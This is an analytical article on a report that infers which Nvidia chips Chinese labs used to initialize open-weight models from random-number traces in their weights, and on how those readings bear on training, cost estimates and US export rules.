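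DeepSeek disclosed that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, and Moonshot disclosed the same for Kimi K2 and K2.5. All three models match Hopper's 132 SMs, a count the H800 shares with the H100. The readings could have contradicted these disclosures. A reading of 108 SMs would have indicated the older A100, and a reading of 78 would have indicated the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

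### What 24 agreements can support

Suppose the method gives a wrong reading with probability p, independently for each model. The probability of 24 correct readings in a row is then

(1 − p)^24

A perfect score on 24 models is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. With an error rate of 11.7 percent, the method would have a 5 percent chance of getting all 24 right.

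The true limit is probably higher because models from one lab aren't independent. A lab tends to reuse its training program, its seeds and its way of splitting a model across GPUs, so a quirk that causes a wrong reading on one model will probably cause one on the lab's other models. Some models even share an initialization. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further, so the two Hopper readings come from the same starting values. The table shows how the limit rises if the 24 models count as fewer independent cases.

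| Independent cases, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

It also matters which chips the 24 models were trained on, but Unemployment Labs doesn't sort the models into Hopper, Blackwell and older chips in its main findings. Most were probably trained on Hopper, since developers used it for most of the large open models of 2024 and 2025.

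A test set made up mostly of Hopper models would still show whether the method sometimes mistakes Hopper for Blackwell, the error that would make DePue's conclusion about the four Chinese labs wrong. Known Blackwell models test whether the method misses Blackwell. Such misses would make DePue's count of Blackwell models too low, but they wouldn't make any of the six Blackwell identifications wrong.

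Even so, a 12 percent error rate, the highest within the limit, would produce six false Blackwell results if DePue had read 50 Hopper models, and six is the number of Blackwell models he reported. The 24 agreements alone can't rule this out, but each of the six models matched at 49 sigma or more, which makes it very hard to believe. Random misreadings should also have produced many different SM counts, but all six readings gave one of the two counts found on Blackwell chips.

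Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash came out in August 2026, after four of the six Blackwell models, and matches Hopper. This is evidence against an error that affects only recent models, which would be harder to catch with older ones. For example, an update to popular training software in early 2026 could have changed how Hopper chips divide work. Models from 2025 would still be identified correctly, but new Hopper models might look like Blackwell. Such an update would also have had to make the method infer 148 SMs for some models and 152 for others.

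Release dates make it possible to test the method on models whose developers did not disclose their hardware. Nvidia's customers began to receive Blackwell chips in large numbers around the end of 2024. A count of 148 or 152 in a model released before then would mean the method was flawed.

### Whether the readings were blind

In a blind test, the person making the reading doesn't know what hardware was disclosed. Unemployment Labs doesn't describe the 24 readings as blind in its main findings, and most of the disclosures were public long before DePue started.

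Knowing a model's hardware in advance could influence an analyst's decisions around the search, although it couldn't give the wrong thread count a score of 20 sigma. The analyst may keep looking for errors after an unexpected result but stop after an expected one, or may drop a model as unreadable because its result doesn't fit. When a developer names several chips for different phases of training, the analyst could also count a match with any of them as agreement.

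Someone else could set up a blind test fairly cheaply. They would rent several kinds of chip, train a dozen small models on them, leaving some tokens in the vocabulary unused, and send DePue the unlabeled weights. Small models would be enough because an embedding table with 50,000 rows and 512 columns has 25.6 million positions, more than 80 times either Blackwell thread count, so nearly all of it would differ between chips.

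### Why disclosed models are not a random sample

Companies that disclose their training hardware may differ from those that don't. Hugging Face surveyed the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and found that Nvidia dominates among developers that disclose their hardware, in both the US and China. A sample of such models will contain few unusual chips and few companies with a reason to hide what they used.

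A company that wanted to hide its hardware could interfere with the method in ways that tests on the 24 models would not detect. It would have reason to remove the trace or make it look like Hopper, but a Chinese lab would gain nothing by making its model look as if it came from restricted chips. The possibility of concealment therefore casts more doubt on some of the Hopper readings than on the Blackwell ones.

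*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* gives some idea of what accuracy to expect, although it covers a different kind of hardware identification. Its method uses numerical patterns in a finished model's outputs to identify the GPU that is running the model. With full access to the model, the method distinguished between GPUs with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. Without that access, it was at best about three times as accurate as random guessing.

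DePue's 24 out of 24 equals the best of these results, but his signal was easier to read. Two GPUs can round numbers in similar ways, so a classifier has to decide between patterns that may overlap. In DePue's method, a thread count either reproduces the starting values or produces unrelated numbers. When the method fails, it should therefore usually give no reading rather than a wrong one, and the score doesn't measure how often that happens.

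### Nemotron-3 Ultra and LongCat-2.0

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is the most useful case because it is a known Blackwell model. Nvidia's technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, according to Unemployment Labs, and the method gives a count of 152 SMs, the same as for Kimi K3. Nvidia is very unlikely to have initialized its own model on a split AMD chip, so the only other known explanation for a count of 152 can be set aside here without a rounding test.

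The agreement is somewhat loose because Nvidia named the GB200 for one phase, and the weights may have been initialized in another. If Nvidia had used the GB200 only late in training, the starting values would normally reflect the count of the earlier chip. The reading of 152 suggests that Nvidia used the GB200, or the GB300, which has the same count, from the beginning.

As the table above shows, one correct case is almost no evidence of how often the method would recognize Blackwell. Nemotron-3 Ultra also supports only the count of 152. Unemployment Labs highlights no similar model for 148, so the evidence for that count depends more on the B300 run with V4-Flash.

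Meituan's LongCat-2.0 tests the method for false positives. When Meituan released the model at the end of June, it said it had used domestic chips for training, as Dotson (2026) reported in *China's Meituan open-sources massive LongCat-2.0 AI model*. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model.

Finding no Nvidia fingerprint supports Meituan's claim more strongly if the method rarely misses Nvidia models. Suppose the method detects the fingerprint in 70 percent of models initialized on Nvidia chips and never in models initialized on other hardware. Finding no fingerprint would then be 3.3 times as likely if Meituan was telling the truth as if it had used Nvidia chips (100 percent against 30 percent). If the method detects only 30 percent of Nvidia models, the ratio falls to 1.4.

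A positive match would be much better evidence. If Meituan's chips run a version of PyTorch that kept the rule for assigning positions, LongCat-2.0 should match a thread count that doesn't belong to any Nvidia chip. Someone who knew the number of cores on the Chinese chip could look for the corresponding thread count.

### Readings by lab and date

Unemployment Labs compares older and newer models from each of the four companies. SM counts follow from the chips named in each reading.

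| Lab | Model | Released | Reading | SMs | Chip the lab disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper | 132 | H800 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 148 | |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper | 132 | H800 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper | 132 | H800 |
| | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | |
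| | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper | 132 | |
| | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 148 | |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper | 132 | |
| | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | |

Every lab moves from Hopper to Blackwell and none moves back, as expected when companies get newer chips. By itself, this is only mild evidence that the readings are right, because randomly shuffling each lab's readings among its own models would produce the same order one time in 24. This calculation counts K2.5 with K2 and K3.1-Pro with K3, which gives nine separate starting points in the table.

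DeepSeek released two models in the same month with different Blackwell counts. This difference is evidence against the idea that a peculiarity of DeepSeek's software caused the readings, because it would probably have affected both models in the same way. A company with two kinds of Blackwell machine could easily have started one model on each.

The table lists no disclosed chip for the older models from MiniMax and Ant Group, so even the Hopper readings for these two companies lack the outside check that DeepSeek and Moonshot provided for theirs.

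### The mixed case of Kimi K2.7-Code

Developers sometimes attach a new component to a finished model, such as an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead. PyTorch fills the new component with random values that reflect the thread count of the chip in use at the time. The rest of the model keeps any traces it already had. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights and one small Blackwell part.

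This makes K2.7-Code a convenient control. Both readings come from the same release, so any error that made all of Moonshot's recent files look as if they came from Blackwell hardware should have affected the whole model.

A result from one block of weights may not apply to the whole model. Someone who had searched only the new part of K2.7-Code would have wrongly concluded that Moonshot started the model on Blackwell. For each of the six models, matches in several blocks from different parts of the network would make this mistake less likely.

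If the reading is right, Moonshot also had more than one type of Blackwell machine. Saleem (2026) reported in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash* that the US accusation in July concerned GB300s. The GB300 combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPU, whereas the new part of K2.7-Code points to the B200 or B300, which are usually installed in servers with Intel or AMD CPUs. But adding a small component takes far less computing power than training a whole model, so a single rented server might have been enough.

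### Why Kimi K3.1-Pro adds little

If K3.1-Pro is K3 with more post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks), it inherited K3's starting values, so both readings describe the same initialization.

The shared seed doesn't prove that K3.1-Pro is a continuation of K3, because Moonshot may use the same seed every time. Two models of the same shape, initialized with that seed by the same program on the same kind of chip, would have identical starting values even if Moonshot then trained them separately. Comparing the trained weights would show which happened, since most of them should be almost the same if K3.1-Pro continues K3, but only the traces of initialization should agree if Moonshot trained it from scratch.

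Either way, a mistake in how DePue interpreted Moonshot's initialization would affect his readings of both models, so he can't use the second to correct the first.

### Labs that still read as Hopper and models with no reading

The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. This slightly strengthens the case against the other four companies, because it shows that recent Chinese models don't all produce a Blackwell reading. Since Hopper here means 132 SMs, the match also implies that these companies didn't initialize the models on the H20.

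But a lab's newest model may be one that the method can't read. If a lab switched to Blackwell and then released such a model, its latest reading would still be Hopper.

CPU initialization, an unusual seed, a modified version of PyTorch, or the use of JAX can make a model unreadable. Google uses JAX for its open Gemma models. LongCat-2.0 is the only unreadable model that Unemployment Labs names in its main findings. Each lab's share of unreadable models would be useful to know, because a Hopper result is weaker evidence of what hardware a company uses if half of its recent models couldn't be read.

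DePue read a GLM model from Zhipu, now known internationally as Z.ai, as Hopper, which may conflict with a public account. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as "powered by Huawei silicon". If GLM-5.2 was the model DePue read, and Zhipu initialized and trained it entirely on Huawei chips, the method would have produced a seriously wrong result.

Less damaging explanations are possible. "Powered by" can refer to the chips that run a model for its users, which may differ from the chips that trained it. Zhipu could also have built GLM-5.2 on weights it had initialized earlier on Nvidia hardware, as Moonshot did with K2.7-Code. Or DePue's newest readable GLM may be an older model. Naming the exact model and checking what Zhipu said about its training would settle the question, and would test the method better than another Hopper model whose developer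 had already disclosed the hardware.

### What an outsider can check

Antipov notes that other specialists can repeat part of the experiments using DePue's scripts and weight samples on GitHub. They don't need a Blackwell chip for the most important part, the thread count, because the layout can be worked out with arithmetic and any computer can calculate Philox.

V4-Flash's input table has 4,096 columns, so row 120,000, counting from zero, begins at position 491,520,000. Dividing that by 303,104, the thread count for 148 SMs, gives 1,621 with a remainder of 188,416. If one GPU filled the whole table from an offset of zero, the row should therefore consist of draw 1,621 from threads 188,416 to 192,511. With Hopper's thread count, it should consist of draw 1,818 from threads 49,152 to 53,247.

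Given the right seed, a short program can generate both versions of a row almost instantly. If training never changed the row, the correct version will have a correlation of nearly 1 with the published weights, while the other's correlation will typically be within about 0.016 of zero. Checking a few rows from different parts of the table is enough to confirm the result.

Other checks need more equipment:

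| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirm the seed and thread count by correlation | Any computer |
| Search again for a seed using preserved rows | One modern GPU, if the seed is a small number |
| Reproduce values bit for bit with a custom program | An Nvidia GPU that rounds as Blackwell does |
| Let ordinary PyTorch choose the thread count | The right type of Blackwell chip |
| Repeat the comparison with AMD | An MI300X and a suitable Nvidia GPU |

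*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) compared several Python libraries with Philox's reference values and found significant inconsistencies, so anyone writing a new program should choose their Philox implementation carefully. In the version PyTorch uses on GPUs, when the key and counter are both zero, one of the four output words should be bc57ac4c in hexadecimal (base 16). A program that fails this test will produce the wrong starting values for every model.

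These inconsistencies are no reason to distrust DePue's result, because a faulty version of Philox would make the method miss a real match rather than produce a false one.

Outsiders who would rather check the developer's original release than DePue's samples need only the file that contains the embedding table. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each model, so they can confirm that the developer hasn't replaced the file since DePue examined it.

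### Objections to the evidence

The 445 exact rows in V4-Flash are direct evidence of how DeepSeek produced the model's starting values. A purchase record or a photograph of a server would hardly be better evidence of that step. DePue's evidence is circumstantial only for the training, although a PC Format heading describes all of it that way.

Owen objects that "the whole finding rests on one inferred number", the thread count. DePue does rely on that number alone to distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, so a lab could have produced the same result by running a modified PyTorch with a Blackwell thread count on Hopper chips.

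The models with disclosed hardware at least partly address this objection. If AI companies often changed the number of threads, some of the 24 readings should have differed from the chips that the developers named. The physical runs can't address it, because they only show what unmodified PyTorch does.

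## What a Blackwell reading implies about training, location and export rules

A Blackwell reading identifies the kind of chip that created a model's starting values. For export policy, it matters more whether the same chips trained the model, how many there were, where they were and whether the lab got access to them lawfully. Answering any of these questions requires further assumptions or evidence from outside the weights.

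DePue's summary in the Unemployment Labs report is cautious, but he drops that caution in the heading of his first finding and in his second finding, where he writes that Chinese labs "started training on Blackwell relatively recently". TechCrunch's claim about training in its November 13 article is no stronger than these findings, though Owen sees a disagreement between the article and the report.

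### From starting values to training

Nothing technical stops a lab from creating a model's weights on one system and training them on another. At 32 bits each, V4-Flash's 284 billion initial weights take up about 1.1 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 15 minutes. Training programs also save their progress regularly, so a lab can stop a run on one cluster and resume it on another.

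A lab might prepare a new model on Blackwells and then train it on Hoppers if it had only a few Blackwell machines and many more Hoppers. Chinese labs do seem to be short of chips. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official quoted in ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, took the alleged reliance on smuggled Blackwells as a sign of a "massive shortfall" of domestic chips.

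A lab might also have moved to Chinese chips after initialization. Engineers who had developed their program on Nvidia hardware might create the weights there before moving the run. Hugging Face found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips alongside Nvidia's, notably Huawei's Ascend series, and The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei chips. But training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in the same article. A lab with enough Blackwell chips for the whole run would therefore have little reason to switch.

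DePue's readings agree with the disclosed training chips of 24 models. This is the best evidence against splits between chip families, so they are probably uncommon, although a lab with few restricted chips may behave differently from labs that publish their hardware.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash matches 148 SMs and its V4-Pro matches 152, which is a little more evidence that each model started on the cluster that later trained it. If DeepSeek's engineers had created both on a shared development machine, the thread counts would probably be the same.

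The layouts could provide stronger evidence. If a model's values fit only a layout in which dozens of GPUs each filled a part, the lab almost certainly initialized the model on a Blackwell cluster, and nobody would assemble a cluster just to generate random numbers. If a single GPU filled whole blocks, the lab could still have initialized the model on a development machine.

The chance of at least one split between Blackwell and other hardware grows with the number of models. If labs split one run in 25, the probability that all five independent runs stayed on Blackwell would be 0.96⁵, or about 82 percent. If they split one in ten, it would be 59 percent. Any given model on DePue's list was probably trained on Blackwell, but it is noticeably less certain that all of them were.

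A model can also be trained only partly on Blackwell. Nvidia names the GB200 for only one phase of Nemotron-3 Ultra's training, and a Chinese lab could likewise have started on Blackwell and finished on other hardware.

### How many chips the training would have needed

DePue's estimates of cluster size assume that no lab split its run. He first calculates how many arithmetic operations the training required, then how many chips could perform them in the time available:

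operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPUs = operations ÷ (peak speed of one GPU × 0.35 × seconds of training)

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections. The 0.35 is the utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

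V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on about 32 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. DePue assumes a run of six to eight weeks and estimates 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs. Using 1,000 GPUs for eight weeks or 1,500 for six implies a peak speed of 1.3 to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. A B200's peak is higher, about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ in the BF16 format. The table shows what the formula gives for several peak speeds.

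| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | GPUs for eight weeks | GPUs for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, BF16 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1,490 | 1,990 |
| B200, BF16 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 660 | 870 |
| B200, FP8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 330 | 440 |

The published estimate is therefore 1.5 to 1.7 times what the formula gives with the B200's BF16 speed. The gap is wider if DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, which the chip handles twice as fast. (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* likewise counts an FP8 operation as half a BF16 one.) DePue may have added work that the formula leaves out, such as post-training, stretches repeated after hardware failures, and attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. He may also have allowed for a slower start on unfamiliar chips. A utilization of 20 to 23 percent would alone give his numbers. His full range for V4-Flash, 250 to 4,500 GPUs, covers all of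 these possibilities.

The same method works somewhat better for V4-Pro. DeepSeek's engineers write that V4.1-Flash activates 8 to 16 billion parameters per token, depending on the task, and that this is a quarter as many as V4-Pro, which suggests about 48 billion for V4-Pro. Training on 33 trillion tokens would then take 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which about 1,400 to 2,100 GB200s could do in two to three months. DePue estimates 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s.

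DePue checked the arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3, for which it gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips. DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. The agreement is less impressive because it depends on knowing how long the run lasted. DeepSeek had also published that figure, 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take about 2,000 to 2,600 H800s over six to eight weeks, but only 1,200 to 1,800 over two to three months, the duration DePue assumes for most of the newer models.

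DeepSeek's figures for V3 also imply a utilization of just under 35 percent. If DePue took his 35 percent from that run, the check was bound to succeed. Either way, it can't show whether labs achieve 35 percent on Blackwell or how long their newer runs lasted. DeepSeek had disclosed its number of training tokens, but according to Emergent, DePue also had to estimate that number for the other companies.

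Initialization on Blackwell is weaker evidence of training on Blackwell for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro, because V4-Flash was small enough that DeepSeek could realistically have trained it on its older machines. At 35 percent utilization, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have needed about 41 days for V4-Flash and about five months for V4-Pro, making them a much less attractive option for the larger model.

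### What the estimates add up to

The table gives DePue's estimates for the five separate training runs and the cost of the best estimate at his assumed price of $70,000 per GPU.

| Model | Best estimate | Range | Cost of best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70–105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140–175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140–210 million |
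| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35–42 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77–116 million |
| Total | 6,600–9,250 | | $460–650 million |

Some of DePue's best estimates look more precise than they are. For Kimi K3, 3,000 GPUs for two months and 2,000 for three both come to 6,000 GPU-months. For Ling-3.1-flash, both ends of the range come to 3,300. In these two cases, DePue apparently estimated the total GPU-months once and divided it by two possible durations. The wider range is the better guide because the narrower one leaves out any uncertainty about that total.

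Antipov reports larger numbers, with about 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five runs together (range 7,000 to 22,000). These exceed the best estimates in the table but fall within the wider ranges. DePue may have revised his figures or used other assumptions in another part of the report. Both Antipov and Owen note that DePue has little confidence in any of his figures.

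The price of $70,000 per chip comes from a Wall Street Journal report on about 36,000 Blackwell chips that a data center operator is installing in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to use. The project will cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip. Unemployment Labs estimates that the largest clusters cost $150 million to $200 million each and that all five together cost more than half a billion dollars. Emergent reports the $150 million to $200 million range as a cost "per lab", which is off by a factor of about four for MiniMax.

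These are prices for buying a cluster, and a lab that rents one pays much less for a single run. Kimi K3's 6,000 GPU-months are about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, a plausible rate chosen for illustration, the run would cost about $18 million, roughly a tenth of the purchase price. DePue also thinks the labs' total spending on restricted GPUs is "likely in the billions of dollars". The weights contain no evidence for or against that, since they don't show whether a lab bought or rented its chips.

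### Where the chips were and who owned them

DePue could reproduce V4-Flash's rows on a B300 that DeepSeek had never used, because every B300 running ordinary PyTorch computes the same values from the same seed. The values therefore can't identify which B300 produced them, where it was or who was using it.

GPU-instance-fingerprint, another project from 2026, ran special code on the chips. DePue had no access to the labs' machines, only the published weights.

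Chinese labs could have found enough capacity abroad for all of these runs. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia are 12 times the upper best estimate for Kimi K3. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Owen, who cites TechCrunch. The five runs together would have needed about 3 percent of that number, though many of the imported chips will have been older than Blackwell and most will have gone to other customers.

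An outsider can learn little about location from the labs' silence. DePue's table lists no disclosed chip for any of the six Blackwell models. In his testimony about an earlier generation, Allen pointed out that if DeepSeek admitted using H100s in its data center, it would be confessing to illegal activity. The same would apply to Blackwell chips in China. But a lab that rented lawfully abroad also had reason to keep quiet, since publicity could lead Washington to stop the practice.

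### What the export rules allowed

Exporting a Blackwell chip to China requires a license because the United States bases its controls on a chip's performance, and Blackwell far exceeds the thresholds. Nvidia was reportedly considering a cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, for China. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that even this version would exceed the thresholds more than 18 times over.

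The H200 has been under separate export rules since December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Chinese firms buy it. The Commerce Department eased its licensing terms in January 2026, and the US government takes 25 percent of the sales. ARY News and The Straits Times report that conditions attached to the approvals have held up shipments, and The Straits Times also reports that Beijing is hesitant to buy. These rules make a Hopper reading legally ambiguous, because a count of 132 SMs could come from an H800 bought before October 2023, a licensed H200 or a smuggled H100.

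A Blackwell reading leaves fewer lawful explanations. If the chips were in China, someone must have exported them without a license or under an unreported one. If they were abroad, legality depends on who owned them. According to Owen's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the ban covers exports to Chinese-owned firms as well as to China, so a Chinese lab couldn't avoid it by buying chips for its own data center in Thailand. The ban didn't cover renting from a non-Chinese company, because the controls applied to exporting a chip and a rented chip stayed where it was.

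In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions. BIS describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments, which implies that the two had not been fully aligned. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, Katie McQue (2026) calls the earlier situation a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely.

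According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule now requires a license for advanced chips if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds license requirements for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

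| How a Chinese lab got to use Blackwell | Before the new rule | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shipped the chips to China | License required | License required |
| A Chinese-owned company bought them abroad | License required | License required |
| The lab rented them from a foreign-owned data center | Generally no license needed for remote use | License required if the computing power is "significant" |

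The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a period of 90 days, which may refer to a later deadline for data centers. All six models were already public by either date, so the old rules apply to how their developers got access.

Remote use could still have been unlawful under the old rules. For instance, a data center could have lied about the buyer to obtain its chips, or a foreign owner could have been acting for a Chinese company. Establishing either would take invoices, shipping records and contracts.

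### Earlier allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot

The allegations that preceded DePue's report describe places and methods. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of Blackwell chips at several thousand. DePue's best estimates for V4-Flash and V4-Pro total between 3,000 and 4,000, which is compatible with that figure, but "several thousand" is too vague for the agreement to be strong evidence.

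According to Bloomberg's summary of the account, companies that develop server equipment inspected the chips abroad before they were dismantled for shipment to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time.

DePue's finding is compatible with Nvidia's answer, which disputed a story about dismantled data centers. DeepSeek could have created both V4 models on Blackwell chips that stayed in a rented building in Southeast Asia.

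The US official who spoke to Reuters in early 2026 believed that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in a data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but wouldn't explain how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Decoder's summary. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. If the official was right about the location, DeepSeek wasn't using those chips remotely in another country, and their export would have been lawful only under an unreported license.

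Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had both acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand. TechCrunch reported that he cited US intelligence sources. The Blackwell reading from Kimi K3's weights is consistent with either route. Under the rules at the time, acquiring the servers would have required a license, but using GB300s in Thailand may have been lawful, depending on who owned them.

The readings make these sources somewhat more credible, because the sources named the right chip generation before anyone could check. But Blackwell was the obvious guess for a lab accused of using Nvidia's best chips, so a mistaken or invented story would probably have included it too. The claims about smuggling and Inner Mongolia still rest on unnamed people. DePue's report cites no earlier allegation about MiniMax or Ant Group, so the readings are its only evidence that those companies used Blackwell.

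### Reading models released under the new rule

Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), published on the same day as DePue's report, describes Chinese companies trying to rent Nvidia computing power outside China. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to tighten limits on remote use. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that by late November new restrictions were already reducing access to chips in the short term.

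Under the new rule, a lab that starts a large model on Blackwell will usually depend on a license somewhere in the supply chain, even if it rents the hardware abroad. A reading alone still won't reveal a violation. The starting values don't show when they were generated, and a model released in spring 2027 could have begun training before the rule took effect. An investigator would need to know both when and where the lab initialized the model.

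Blackwell readings may also become rarer for a reason unrelated to the chips, because developers who know of the trace can stop leaving it.
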